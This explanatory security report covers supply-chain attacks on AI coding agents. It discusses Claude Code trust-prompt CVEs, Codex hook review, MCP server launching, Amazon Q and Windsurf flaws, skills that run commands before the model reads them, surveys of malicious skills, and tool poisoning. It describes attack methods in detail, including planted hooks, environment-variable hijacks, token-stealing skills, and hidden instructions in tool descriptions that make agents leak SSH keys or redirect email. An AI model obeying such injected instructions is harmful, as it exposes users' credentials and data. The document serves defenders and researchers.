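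Anthropic's fix for this second flaw stopped MCP servers from starting before the user approved them, regardless of the repository's settings. It was stronger than the fix for the first flaw because it changed what the program does.

The third flaw could leak a user's API key without running any code from the repository. Project settings can define environment variables, including the one that sets the address for Claude Code's requests to Anthropic. The researchers redirected these requests through a program on their own machine and saw that Claude Code sent several before they had answered the trust prompt. Every request contained their full API key in readable form. A malicious repository could have redirected the key to an attacker's server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) confirms that the victim only had to start Claude Code in that repository. Anthropic fixed the flaw by delaying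 all network requests until the user accepts the trust prompt.

An attacker with the key could run up charges on the victim's account. The key could also give access to a workspace, where several API keys share stored files. The researchers showed that one stolen key was enough to read and delete files there, including those colleagues had uploaded, and to add new ones. They argue that this flaw could do wider damage than the other two, which each compromised one developer's machine. The comparison somewhat understates the first two flaws, since malicious code with the developer's rights could often find the same key along with other credentials.

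| | Hook after an unclear prompt | MCP servers approved by the repository | Exposed API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
| Worked before the user accepted the prompt? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report to Anthropic | 21 July 2025 | 3 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Fix | 26 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 28 December 2025 |
| Advisory | 29 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
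| First fixed version | 1.0.87 | 1.0.111 | 2.0.65 |

Secondary accounts often confuse the identifiers. A CVE number is an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, while numbers that begin with GHSA belong to GitHub's own advisories. The title of the Check Point study names both CVE numbers, but neither of them covers the hook flaw, which has only a GitHub advisory. The wording of GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) adds to the confusion, because it refers to code that runs before the user accepts the trust prompt and does not mention MCP servers. (GitLab also dates the hook advisory to 3 September, five days later than Check Point does.)

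GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) has almost the same title as CVE-2025-59536 but describes a fourth flaw, which other researchers found. It involves Yarn, another JavaScript package manager. Checking the installed Yarn version could execute code named in the project's Yarn configuration before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic had fixed the flaw by November 2025.

GitLab lists both the hook flaw and the consent bypass at a severity of 8.8 out of 10, although only the bypass worked without the user's agreement. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) rates the key exposure at 5.3 (medium) on a newer version of the scale. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no known exploitation as of the day of publication.

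Donenfeld and Vanunu describe three ways malicious settings could reach a victim. An attacker could hide them in a contribution that also contains useful changes, publish an attractive project that includes them, or take over one developer's account and add the settings to a company's internal code. In each case, anyone who looks can see the settings, but the researchers worry that developers think of these files as metadata and check them less carefully than source code.

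### Current rules in Claude Code and Gemini CLI

In an interactive session, Claude Code now runs no hooks from any settings file, including the user's own, until the user accepts the trust prompt. Trusting a folder can also extend trust to the folders inside it. Anthropic says the acceptance lasts for only one session if the user starts Claude Code directly in the home directory, which usually contains all of a person's projects. Accepting the prompt once still activates all the hooks in a project's settings, because Claude Code has no separate review for them.

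When a script runs Claude Code unattended, the program never shows the trust prompt and treats the folder as trusted. Anthropic states that hooks in a repository's settings then run even if the user has never trusted the folder. It advises anyone who scripts Claude Code over other people's repositories to review the settings first or turn hooks off for that run. But hooks in a project's subagents run only if someone has actually accepted the trust prompt, and running an unattended session doesn't count as accepting it.

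Gemini CLI handles the same situation more cautiously. If its folder-trust feature is on and a script starts it in an untrusted folder, it exits with an error, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. Operators can bypass the check, but only deliberately. This default is safer for build servers, which often hold valuable credentials and may process code from strangers. It is also less convenient, because a script that worked on a developer's laptop may fail elsewhere.

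In an interactive session, Gemini CLI runs in a restricted mode when the folder is untrusted. It ignores the project's settings, so any hooks in them should stay inactive. According to Google, it also does not connect to MCP servers or load custom commands. Besides asking whether the user trusts the folder, the trust prompt warns about specific dangers in the project's settings, such as automatic approval of certain tools or an attempt to turn off the sandbox.

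### Codex's hook review

Codex gained hooks later than Claude Code. In March 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks Deep Dive* (Vaughan, 2026) described three hook events, all experimental and off by default. OpenAI has since turned hooks on by default and added more events. After a user trusts a project, Codex now also requires a second decision before it runs the project's hooks.

According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex made this change over three releases. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from projects that the user had not trusted. Version 0.129.0 began skipping each command hook, even in a trusted project, until the user had reviewed and approved its exact definition. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. OpenAI says that when hooks need review at startup, Codex prints a warning that directs users to a menu where they can inspect and approve them.

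The review relies on a cryptographic hash, a short value that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes. When a user approves a hook with definition *d*, Codex stores the hash *H(d)*. If the definition is *d′* at a later session, Codex runs the hook only if

*H(d′)* = *H(d)*.

A new or altered hook definition has a different hash, so Codex skips the hook and marks it for review. This approval is content-bound, meaning that it lapses when the approved content changes. It protects a developer who trusted a project months ago and now downloads a commit that adds a malicious hook. In Claude Code, the original trust decision would cover the new hook too.

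Codex requires the same review for hooks in plugins. Installing or enabling a plugin in Codex does not approve its hooks, whereas in Claude Code they become active along with the plugin. Codex exempts hooks that an organization's administrators manage. It also has an option, with "dangerously" in its name, to skip the review for one run. This option is meant for automated systems that have already checked their hooks by other means.

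The hash covers only the hook's definition, which is often a short command that runs a script stored elsewhere. When the script is in the repository, as in several of OpenAI's own examples, anyone with permission to commit can replace it, and Codex will run the new version under the old approval. Datadog Security Labs makes the same point about any other file the definition refers to. A user who reviews only the definition may also approve a harmless-looking command without reading the code it runs.

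OpenAI could include the script in the hash, but developers would then have to approve the hook again after every edit to the script. The hash would also have to cover any other files the script loads. Even a complete hash would leave other ways to start code in a trusted project, because the review covers only hooks. It does not cover local MCP servers, which Datadog Security Labs used in its Codex test.

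## Tool servers and environment settings that start programs

An agent program starts both local MCP servers and hooks by running commands from a settings file. A hook's command usually does one job and exits. A server's command should start a program that keeps running and offers tools to the model, but the agent program can't check whether it does without running the command.

### How a local server starts

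Each local server has a definition, an entry in a settings file that names a program and the arguments to start it with. In Codex, according to Datadog Security Labs, a project's definition can also set the program's working folder, give it environment variables, and list variables that Codex should pass on from its own environment. The part of the agent program that connects to servers is called the client. It brings a local server into use in five steps:

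1. The client reads the definition.
2. It launches the named program as a subprocess, which is a process that another process starts.
3. The client and the program establish which protocol version and optional features they share.
4. The client asks for a list of the server's tools and gives their names and descriptions to the model.
5. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server.

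The Model Context Protocol specification calls this arrangement the stdio transport because the two sides exchange messages over standard input and output, the basic text channels of any process. The server's code starts running at step 2, before the model has received any tool names, so it runs even if the model never uses the server.

Step 3 changed in the version of the protocol released on 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), that version removed the fixed opening exchange that every connection used to need. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Servers must still answer a request to describe themselves, but clients don't have to send it. These changes don't delay the launch, because a local program must be running before it can answer any request.

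The change can also cause the command in a definition to run twice before the client has listed any tools. Some older servers exit if they receive any request before the old opening exchange. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, part of the documentation for the official TypeScript software development kit (SDK), the kit handles these servers by starting a short-lived copy of the server program to find out which protocol version it supports, then starting the program again for real use.

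The command runs even if it has nothing to do with MCP. The security company OX Security tested this with the official SDKs and found that the client returns an error only after the command has executed.

### Local permissions and remote servers

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It adds that the stdio transport is not a sandbox, and that anyone who wants to run servers with fewer privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. The maintainers therefore do not accept security reports that show only that a local server can crash or hang its client.

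Without added isolation, a server that offers only a weather tool can read the user's SSH keys. Permission prompts for tool calls don't prevent this, because the server process can open files and network connections without going through the client.

A remote server's code runs on its operator's machines. In the current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, each message to such a server is a web request to a single address. Adding a remote server to a repository's project settings therefore doesn't start a new program on the developer's computer. The server still receives whatever the agent sends it, and its tool descriptions still reach the model.

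Remote servers have sometimes been able to run local code indirectly. When a server requires a login, it gives the client the address of a login page to open. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if a client opens the address through a command shell, it may execute commands hidden in the address. The guidance forbids clients from using a shell for this and requires them to reject anything other than an ordinary web address.

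A local server can also communicate over HTTP, as a remote one does. The user could then start it by hand, avoiding the automatic launch, but other programs on the machine, and in some circumstances web pages, might be able to reach it. The guidance recommends stdio for local servers because stdio limits access to just the client.

### Datadog's tests of August 2026

Datadog Security Labs tested Codex with a local MCP server because Codex had begun to review hooks separately. The project's server started without a second review once the researchers had trusted the folder. The same happened in Adversa AI's TrustFall tests of four other agents.

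This gap makes the hook review less useful, because the command that starts a server can do anything a hook's command can. A cautious user who trusts a project in order to work on it, and then rejects all its hooks, may not realise that a program from that project is already running.

The second test used Claude Code, whose project settings can define environment variables for the session and the programs it starts. During startup, Claude Code runs the version-control program Git to gather information about the repository, without waiting for the model. The researchers used a project's environment setting to change which program Claude Code found when it looked for Git. After they trusted the folder, Claude Code ran a program from the repository instead of Git.

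This setting is harder to spot than a hook or a server definition because it contains no command. Claude Code's developers chose the command, and the repository changed only which program that command's name referred to. Someone who searched the project's settings for hooks and servers would have found nothing.

Forbidding projects to set dangerous variables gives only partial protection, because nobody can write a complete list of them. As Datadog puts it, "any program can assign executable meaning to its environment". A variable that one program ignores can make another load extra code, so the list would have to cover every program that the agent, its servers or the project's own build might start, including programs that don't exist yet. It would also have to cover variables that cause harm without starting anything, such as the one Donenfeld and Vanunu used to redirect Claude Code's requests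 and capture the user's API key.

A list of permitted variables is safer than a list of blocked ones. If it omits a harmless variable, a project may stop working until someone adds it, but no code runs. An agent program could also run its own startup checks with a fixed environment and the full path to Git, so that a project's variables would reach only the programs the user had asked for.

Datadog publishes a search for many of the relevant setting names, but warns that an empty result does not prove a repository safe. It recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Security teams can also watch for agents that start Git, Python, Node.js or a shell from inside a project folder, especially before the first prompt. This also happens in legitimate projects, so Datadog advises combining several signals, including which process started the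 program and where the program is stored.

### The Amazon Q flaw

Amazon treated a similar startup path as a vulnerability and fixed it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, described the problem in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, a bulletin published on 23 June 2026. If a user of Amazon Q Developer, the company's coding assistant, opened a malicious project and trusted it when prompted, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The fault was in Language Servers for AWS, a component of Amazon Q's plugins for VS Code, JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio.

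The security company Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April and Amazon fixed it on 12 May, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*. A file in the repository could register and start an attacker's MCP server, which could then steal the developer's AWS credentials. The damage depended on what those credentials allowed, which for some developers includes access to production systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10 on the newer version of the standard scale and 7.8 on the older one.

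AWS stresses that the user had to trust the project, but The Hacker News (2026) reports Wiz's objection that Amazon Q had no separate consent step for the MCP servers. Both descriptions are accurate, but the fix addresses Wiz's objection by flagging an untrusted server and letting the developer reject its command before it runs. Datadog published its Codex result almost three months after that fix, and Codex still required no approval for a project's servers beyond trust in the folder.

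CVE-2026-12957 also differs from CVE-2025-59536 in Claude Code because the Amazon Q user had already made one decision. In Claude Code, a repository could approve its own servers before the user had answered the trust prompt.

Version 1.65.0 of Language Servers for AWS fixed the flaw. AWS tells customers to install 1.69.0 or later, which also fixes CVE-2026-12958, a failure to check whether links in a project pointed to files outside the trusted folder. AWS offers no workaround, so users have to update their plugins. The first plugin versions with both fixes are 2.20 for VS Code, 4.3 for JetBrains, 2.7.4 for Eclipse and 1.94.0.0 for Visual Studio.

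### OX Security's case against the SDKs

Amazon fixed its own product, but in April 2026 OX Security argued that the underlying problem was in the official SDKs, which many developers use to build MCP clients. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* criticizes the SDKs for running whatever command is in the configuration without checking it or warning the developer. It calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" that every product built on the SDKs inherits.

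Many of OX's examples are web applications. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let anyone who could reach its web interface add a local server. That server ran on the machine hosting LangFlow, not on the visitor's own computer, so a stranger could run commands on the host without logging in. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow reachable from the internet. Another platform, Letta AI, offered only remote servers in its interface, but the software behind the interface also accepted local ones. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms in total.

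OX reports more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could take over. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that supports OX and promotes its author's security product, lists 73 million downloads of the Python SDK, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP. These total 152 million, but LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation can count more than once. Also, a product is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command it runs.

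The flaws in particular products are better evidence. OX lists ten affected products under nine CVE numbers (two products share one). When it published the list, OX marked three products (including LiteLLM) as patched, six as reported but not patched, and one as "warning".

### The maintainers' reply

OX contacted Anthropic, which created MCP, on 7 January 2026 and proposed changes to the SDKs. Anthropic declined to make them. In a reply that flyingpenguin quotes from OX's report, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how local servers work and said that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, which makes a popular library for building agents, answered that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP's developers said they were following the specification. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic later revised its security documentation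 to advise caution with stdio servers.

bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes flexibility as the core of the maintainers' argument: MCP should work as a universal standard, so it avoids strict limits on what developers can run. This is a reasonable position for a client on a developer's own machine. People write MCP servers in many languages and start them in many ways, and a client that supports them all needs to be able to start almost any program. Most programming languages have a standard function that does the same, and few people would call that function a vulnerability.

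The argument is weaker for web applications, where the person who supplies the command doesn't own the machine that runs it. A developer who adds a form for connecting new tools may not realise that the form lets visitors run commands. Several independent teams made this mistake, which suggests that the SDKs gave them too little warning.

Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had guarded against this danger by permitting only certain commands and removing special characters from input. OX bypassed these checks in a single step because one of the permitted programs could be used to run other commands. OX concludes that filters in individual products are not enough.

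According to flyingpenguin, OX proposed four remedies:

- The SDKs would run only commands declared in a manifest, a file that lists them in advance.
- The SDKs would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to set a flag marked as dangerous before their product could run commands built from changing input.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers with a verified identity. (OX had managed to place a proof-of-concept malicious server in nine of eleven marketplaces.)

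OX's success against Flowise is evidence against blocking programs by name, since a permitted program may be able to start a forbidden one. The flag would be easy to add and would supply the missing warning, but it would not protect users of a product whose developer set it without adding other checks. A manifest would help most with web applications, because visitors could choose only from servers that the operator had prepared. It would help less against a malicious repository unless someone else had to sign the manifest, because the repository's author could write that too.

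OX also claims that one change to the SDKs would "instantly" protect every product built on them. But each product would first have to adopt the new version, and the change would not protect products that start servers with their own code.

### Windsurf and CVE-2026-30615

OX also studied coding agents on developers' own machines. It considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the AI code editor Windsurf vulnerable, but says that an attacker could exploit only Windsurf without any user interaction.

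Malicious instructions in a web page could cause Windsurf's agent to edit the file that defines the user's MCP servers and register a new local server, according to *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Windsurf would then run the server's command without further action by the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) gives the flaw, found in version 1.9544.26, a severity of 8.0.

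OX calls the attack "zero-click", which is a slight exaggeration because, in its technical account, the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. After that, Windsurf changed the file without first showing the user the change, and started the server without asking for approval. Cursor told OX that its users must accept an edit to the equivalent file.

This case supports the maintainers' position more than OX's. A warning flag in an SDK would probably not have prevented it, because an editor that supports local servers has to start the programs listed in its definitions file. Windsurf lacked an approval step for the edit or the launch, and adding one was up to Windsurf.

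### What MCP asks of clients before a launch

The maintainers do set some rules for clients. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed them in July 2025, before OX's research, and now has final status. The rules cover one-click installation, in which a user follows a link or presses a button and the client sets up the server. VS Code and Cursor already asked for consent, but Delimarsky was concerned that other clients might run the command silently.

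The current guidance requires any client that offers one-click setup to show the exact command in full, including its arguments, and to identify the operation as potentially dangerous because it executes code on the user's system. The client must also get explicit approval before it continues and let the user cancel.

Other measures are only recommendations. Clients should highlight suspicious commands, such as those that delete files or ask for administrator rights, and warn that a server has the same privileges as the client. They should also run servers in a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network, and let the user grant more when a server needs it. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands despite the warnings, and that attackers may disguise a command as a legitimate one. The sandbox would limit a malicious server most, because it still works after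 the user approves a malicious command.

The requirements also don't cover most of the ways a server definition can reach a client. Delimarsky mentions that attackers might distribute malicious configurations through repositories, but the mandatory rules apply only to one-click setup.

| Who supplies the command | Example | What the user decides before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher of an installation link | One-click setup | Whether to approve the exact command, if the client follows the guidance |
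| The author of a repository | Codex in Datadog's test | Whether to trust the folder |
| The author of a repository | Amazon Q since its fix | Whether to trust the folder, and whether to reject the server's command |
| A visitor to a web application | LangFlow | Nothing, since the operator of the machine is not asked |
| The author of a web page, by way of the agent | Windsurf | Nothing, once the user has submitted the prompt |

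The July 2026 version of the specification did not close this gap. Its list of changes includes several stricter rules for logging in to remote servers but no new rule on consent before a local server starts. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, writes in its guidance on MCP that the specification "falls short on key security and privacy protections", a criticism that covers much more than the launch of local servers.

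Delimarsky's proposal also lets servers that users have already installed keep working without a new approval. The guidance has no rule for a definition that someone changes after the user has approved it.

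## Skills that load themselves and run commands first

A hook or a local MCP server usually needs an entry in a settings file, but a skill only has to be in a folder that the agent searches. The model can then use the skill without the user asking for it. In Claude Code, using a skill can run shell commands before the model has read the skill's instructions.

### How an agent finds and loads a skill

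Each skill's folder contains a text file called SKILL.md. The file usually opens with frontmatter, a header with fields for the skill's name, description and options. The instructions follow.

The model starts a session with a list of skill names and descriptions, and a skill's full text loads only if the model selects it as relevant. In Claude Code, the user can also load a skill by typing its name, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Codex works much the same way, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, but its list also includes each skill's file path.

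Loading skills in stages saves room in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Claude Code gives the list of skills about 1% of the window by default, and Codex about 2%. If the list is too long, both programs shorten the descriptions, and Codex may leave some skills out.

One of Anthropic's examples is a skill that summarizes uncommitted changes to a project. A user who asks "What did I change?" can activate the skill without knowing it exists. Claude Code normally keeps the skill's instructions in the conversation for the rest of the session, so they can also influence its responses to later requests on other subjects.

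Claude Code now treats custom commands, which developers used to run by typing their names, as a kind of skill. Anthropic notes that the model can invoke them too. The model may therefore run a seemingly relevant command that a developer wrote to run by hand, unless the developer edits the command to prevent this.

### Where skills come from

Claude Code finds skills in six kinds of place.

| Source | Who adds the skill | When it is available |
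|---|---|---|
| Managed policy | The organization's administrators | For everyone in the organization |
| Personal folder | The developer | In all of the developer's projects |
| Project folder | Anyone who can commit to the repository | In that project |
| Nested folder inside a project | Anyone who can commit to the repository | Once the model has read or edited a file in that part of the project |
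| Additional folder | Whoever controls that folder | Once the user adds the folder to the session |
| Plugin | The plugin's author | While the plugin is enabled |

A skill can therefore be active on a machine where nobody chose to install it. Cloning a repository also downloads its project skills. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) adds that a package inside a large repository can bring its own skills even if the top-level folder looks clean. Skills in additional folders are also easy to overlook, because adding a folder generally gives Claude Code access to its files without loading its configuration, but it does load skills. Claude Code also watches its skill folders, so a skill in a newly downloaded commit can become available mid-session.

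Skills with the same name can replace one another. In Claude Code, managed skills override personal ones, and personal skills override project ones. All three override the skills that come with the program, so a repository can replace Anthropic's code-review skill with its own version. In Gemini CLI, project skills have the highest priority, according to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, so a repository can replace a skill that the user installed personally. Codex keeps both versions and can show both in its menu. Such clashes are likely, since *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 58.73% of 1.43 million public skills share a name with at least one other.

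### Settings that require an explicit call

In Claude Code, a skill's author can set `disable-model-invocation` in the frontmatter. Only the user can then invoke the skill, and the model no longer receives its description. If the model calls the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way. Anthropic recommends the setting for skills with side effects, such as deploying software: "You don't want Claude deciding to deploy because your code looks ready." Since version 2.1.215, two of Anthropic's own skills, which check and review code, also run only when the user invokes them.

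Codex has an equivalent option, `allow_implicit_invocation`. It defaults to true, which lets the model choose the skill, and an author can set it to false.

Both options are in the skill's own files, so they depend on the author, and an attacker who wants the model to choose the skill won't use them. Claude Code users can protect themselves through their own settings, which let them limit a skill to manual use or hide it without editing its files, though this doesn't work for skills from plugins. They can also use permission rules to stop the model from invoking particular skills or all skills. Codex users can disable individual skills in their personal configuration.

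Gemini CLI must ask the user for permission every time the model triggers a skill, rather than relying on the skill's author. The model calls a special tool to propose the skill, and the user then sees a confirmation prompt with the skill's details, according to Google's *Agent Skills*. This comes closest to explicit activation, but someone who uses many skills will see the prompt often and may start to approve it out of habit.

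### Clawsights and the commands that run first

Some Claude Code skills contain shell commands that supply up-to-date information. For example, a skill that summarizes a proposed code change can include commands that download the change and the comments on it. Claude Code runs each command and replaces it with its output before the model receives the text, so the model doesn't have to determine which commands to run. Anthropic describes this step as "preprocessing, not something Claude executes".

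Datadog Security Labs tested how an attacker could misuse this feature, starting with a real skill called Clawsights. Its website had a leaderboard where Claude Code users could compare their usage. The skill obtained the user's GitHub access token, a credential that can give access to private repositories, and sent it to the site with a usage report. Datadog Security Labs considers this deliberate credential theft. A careless developer might have collected the token just to identify users, but the site's operator would still have received the same access.

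The researchers first ran the skill almost unchanged, redirecting the upload to their own server. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, recognized the attempt to steal the token and refused. They then moved the theft into commands that Claude Code would run while preparing the skill's text, and had the skill request advance approval for shell commands. The model again refused, writing "I'm not going to execute this skill", but Claude Code had already sent the token.

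Mint Security's *The Invisible Execute* reports the same result from a skill disguised as a project status report. The model read the skill's source files, identified the theft and refused to cooperate, but the researchers' server had already received the data.

As with hooks, training a model to refuse malicious instructions cannot stop commands that the host program runs. The model's last chance to prevent them is when it decides whether to load the skill, normally based on only the skill's name and description. If the user types the skill's name, the model doesn't make that decision.

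The model also did not refuse reliably when it had a chance to intervene. In Datadog's later tests with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code consistently ran the Clawsights skill without identifying the theft. Datadog says it observed this in its own runs and does not guarantee how any version of the model will behave.

Administrators can turn the feature off with the `disableSkillShellExecution` setting. Claude Code then replaces each command with a notice that policy has disabled it. The setting covers skills from personal, project, plugin and additional folders, but not skills that Anthropic bundles or that administrators deploy. Individual users can also turn on this setting, though Anthropic says it is most useful in managed settings, which users cannot override.

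flyingpenguin's *AI Loading Unsigned Markdown is a Context-Trust Defect* points out that the setting is off by default and argues that it should be on. Skills that rely on the commands would work less smoothly. However, the model could often gather the same information with its own tools, and those calls would go through the usual permission checks. Mint Security suggests that Claude Code could instead show users the commands before running them. It also asks Anthropic to check whether Claude Code's sandbox covers this step, because the sandbox may apply only to commands that the model issues.

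The feature is Claude Code's own addition to the open standard for skills. Anthropic says it does not work in the claude.ai chat or through the API.

### Skills that approve their own tools

A skill's frontmatter can also list tools that the model may use without asking the user. In *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?*, Evans (2026) tested this for the security company HiddenLayer with a skill that summarized a web page and then contacted an outside server. Claude Code asked permission to fetch the page but not to contact the server, because the skill had pre-approved the command for that. Other researchers had found that Claude Code still asked in this situation, so Evans suspects that its behaviour has changed.

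The user may see no sign that anything unusual is about to happen. Claude Code's menu shows a skill's name and description, but the model also receives a separate field about when to use the skill. Evans put instructions in that field, and the model followed them even though the menu didn't show them. A skill's author can also remove it from the menu and leave the model to trigger it. Anthropic intends this option for background knowledge, such as how an old system works. The skill registries ClawHub and skills.sh also showed the additional fields only if a visitor opened the raw file.

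Frontmatter can weaken other defences too. A skill can choose which model runs it, and Evans received no refusals after selecting a less capable one. A skill can also waste money by choosing a larger model and higher effort. Summarizing a web page cost $0.0274 with a small model at low effort and $0.1451 with a large one at high effort. Evans also found that Claude Code did not ask before writing to a project's memory files, which later sessions read. A malicious skill could leave an instruction there that remains after the user deletes the skill. Evans recommends that security teams scan frontmatter as well as instructions and code, and consider banning certain fields.

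Evans reports no reply from Anthropic. Anthropic's documentation, the closest thing to a published position, presents pre-approval as an intended feature with two limits. The approval ends when the user sends the next message, and a project skill's approval takes effect only after the user has trusted the folder. Anthropic advises users to review project skills before trusting the folder, "since a skill can grant itself broad tool access". Mint Security observed the same behaviour but did not report it as a vulnerability because Anthropic had documented it.

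The one-turn limit reduces the risk, but a single turn is long enough to steal a credential. The `allowed-tools` field only adds to what the model can do without a permission prompt. Its name is misleading because it suggests a restriction, when the model can still use every other tool under the normal permission rules. An author can remove tools with a separate field, but a malicious author has no reason to use it.

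### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Surveys of public skills report very different rates of malicious or vulnerable skills, partly because they count different things. The author of a malicious skill intends harm, whereas a vulnerable skill may come from an honest author but contain a mistake that someone else can exploit, for instance by sending the agent a specially written email.

Liu and colleagues counted both. They collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, and analysed the remaining 31,132 with code-scanning rules and language-model classifiers. They report at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. In a comparison with human labels for 200 skills, the tool's precision was 86.7% (the share of its findings that were correct) and its recall was 82.5% (the share of real cases that it found). If these rates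 held for the whole sample, the corrected figure would be

26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%.

False alarms and missed cases thus nearly cancel out, so the high rate comes from the broad definition rather than from detection errors. The definition includes deliberate theft, but also unpinned dependencies and requests for more permissions than a skill needs. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, though much of what the tool flagged in them was probably legitimate. Liu and colleagues found patterns that "strongly suggest malicious intent" in 5.2% of skills, but did not confirm that these skills were malicious. The count may also omit some malicious skills, because 7,353 of the collected skills came from repositories that no longer existed.

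A much narrower definition gives a much lower rate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, studied all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and excluded deliberate malware. They looked for skills that could pass text from the agent, without an effective check, to a function that executes commands or code. One travel skill, for example, inserted the destination city's name directly into a shell command.

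The automated analysis flagged 848 skills. Human review confirmed that 315 were exploitable, or 37.1% of the flagged skills and about 0.65% of the registry. Most of the others were errors in the automated analysis. A second reviewer labelled all 848 independently, and agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.645, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most disagreements were about whether the agent or the person running the system controlled certain inputs. The 315 is a lower bound because the main analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and an initial filter missed roughly a tenth of the vulnerable skills. Extending the analysis to two more types of JavaScript file added 32 confirmed cases.

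An attacker cannot always reach an exploitable flaw in a skill. Li, Guo and colleagues gave 200 of the flagged skills to an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small and relatively old model, and hid commands in the content it processed. The agent ran the hidden command in 97 cases, but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 10. In most of the others, the agent's own shell executed the command while starting the skill, whether or not the skill was vulnerable. When the researchers let the agent start programs without a shell, only those 10 attacks still worked. They therefore recommend that agent programs stop passing skill arguments through a shell, which requires no edits to the skills. The rates may differ for stronger models.

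Surveys of malicious skills face a different problem, since most skills are harmless and even a good scanner raises many false alarms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, built a scanner that analyses a skill's instructions and code together. They illustrate the need for this with a presentation skill that told the agent to run a "backup" script after editing. The instruction looked routine, but the script uploaded the user's file to an outside server. On a test set of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the scanner had an average precision of 80.2% and a recall of 95.2%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 23.5% of the harmless skills. In a registry where 1% of skills were malicious, its precision would fall to about

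(0.01 × 0.952) / (0.01 × 0.952 + 0.99 × 0.235) ≈ 4%.

A scanner can therefore flag many times as many skills as are malicious. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 from ClawHub after additional tests and manual checks. They also cite earlier counts by the security companies Snyk and Koi Security.

| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh | Any security issue | 36.8% |
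| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two other marketplaces | Malicious, careless or risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | 48,682 from ClawHub | Unintentional flaws that reviewers confirmed as exploitable | 0.65% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 from ClawHub | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh | Confirmed malicious payloads | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 from ClawHub | Confirmed malicious skills | 0.95% |

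The measured share of malicious skills also depends on when researchers measure it. Koi Security examined ClawHub when it was small, so one attacker who uploaded hundreds of skills could change the share considerably. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace. The share also does not measure how many people install malicious skills. Another campaign, in July 2026, reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted.

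All of these surveys assign a result to each skill, but skills can depend on other skills, packages and online services. Jia and colleagues mapped these dependencies for their 1.43 million skills but did not estimate a vulnerability rate. Their tool achieved an F1 score of 0.95 against human labels (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). They found that 98% of the dependencies on axios, the library that an attacker compromised in March 2026, were indirect, so a reviewer who read only the skill itself would have missed them. A skill that depends on axios did not necessarily use a malicious version, however. They also found copies of a known malicious skill in a public repository and reported them to its developers. They recommend that skill developers keep a lockfile-like record of the exact version and source of every skill they reuse.

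## Tool descriptions and rule files that act without a tool call

Text can also lead an agent to misuse its permissions. Soon after an agent connects to an MCP server, the model receives the descriptions of all the server's tools, which it needs to choose the right tool for a task. A tool's description can therefore affect how the model uses the other tools, even if the model never calls that tool.

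### The first reports of tool poisoning

The security company Invariant Labs named this problem "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025. In the first experiment in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the company gave Cursor an addition tool whose description contained hidden instructions. Cursor's agent read the user's private SSH key and passed it to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded view of the request didn't show the key.

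In the second experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted server that could send email. The adding tool's description now contained instructions about email. When the user asked Cursor to send a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead of the recipient the user had named. An attacker could therefore misuse the trusted server without the agent calling the malicious tool.

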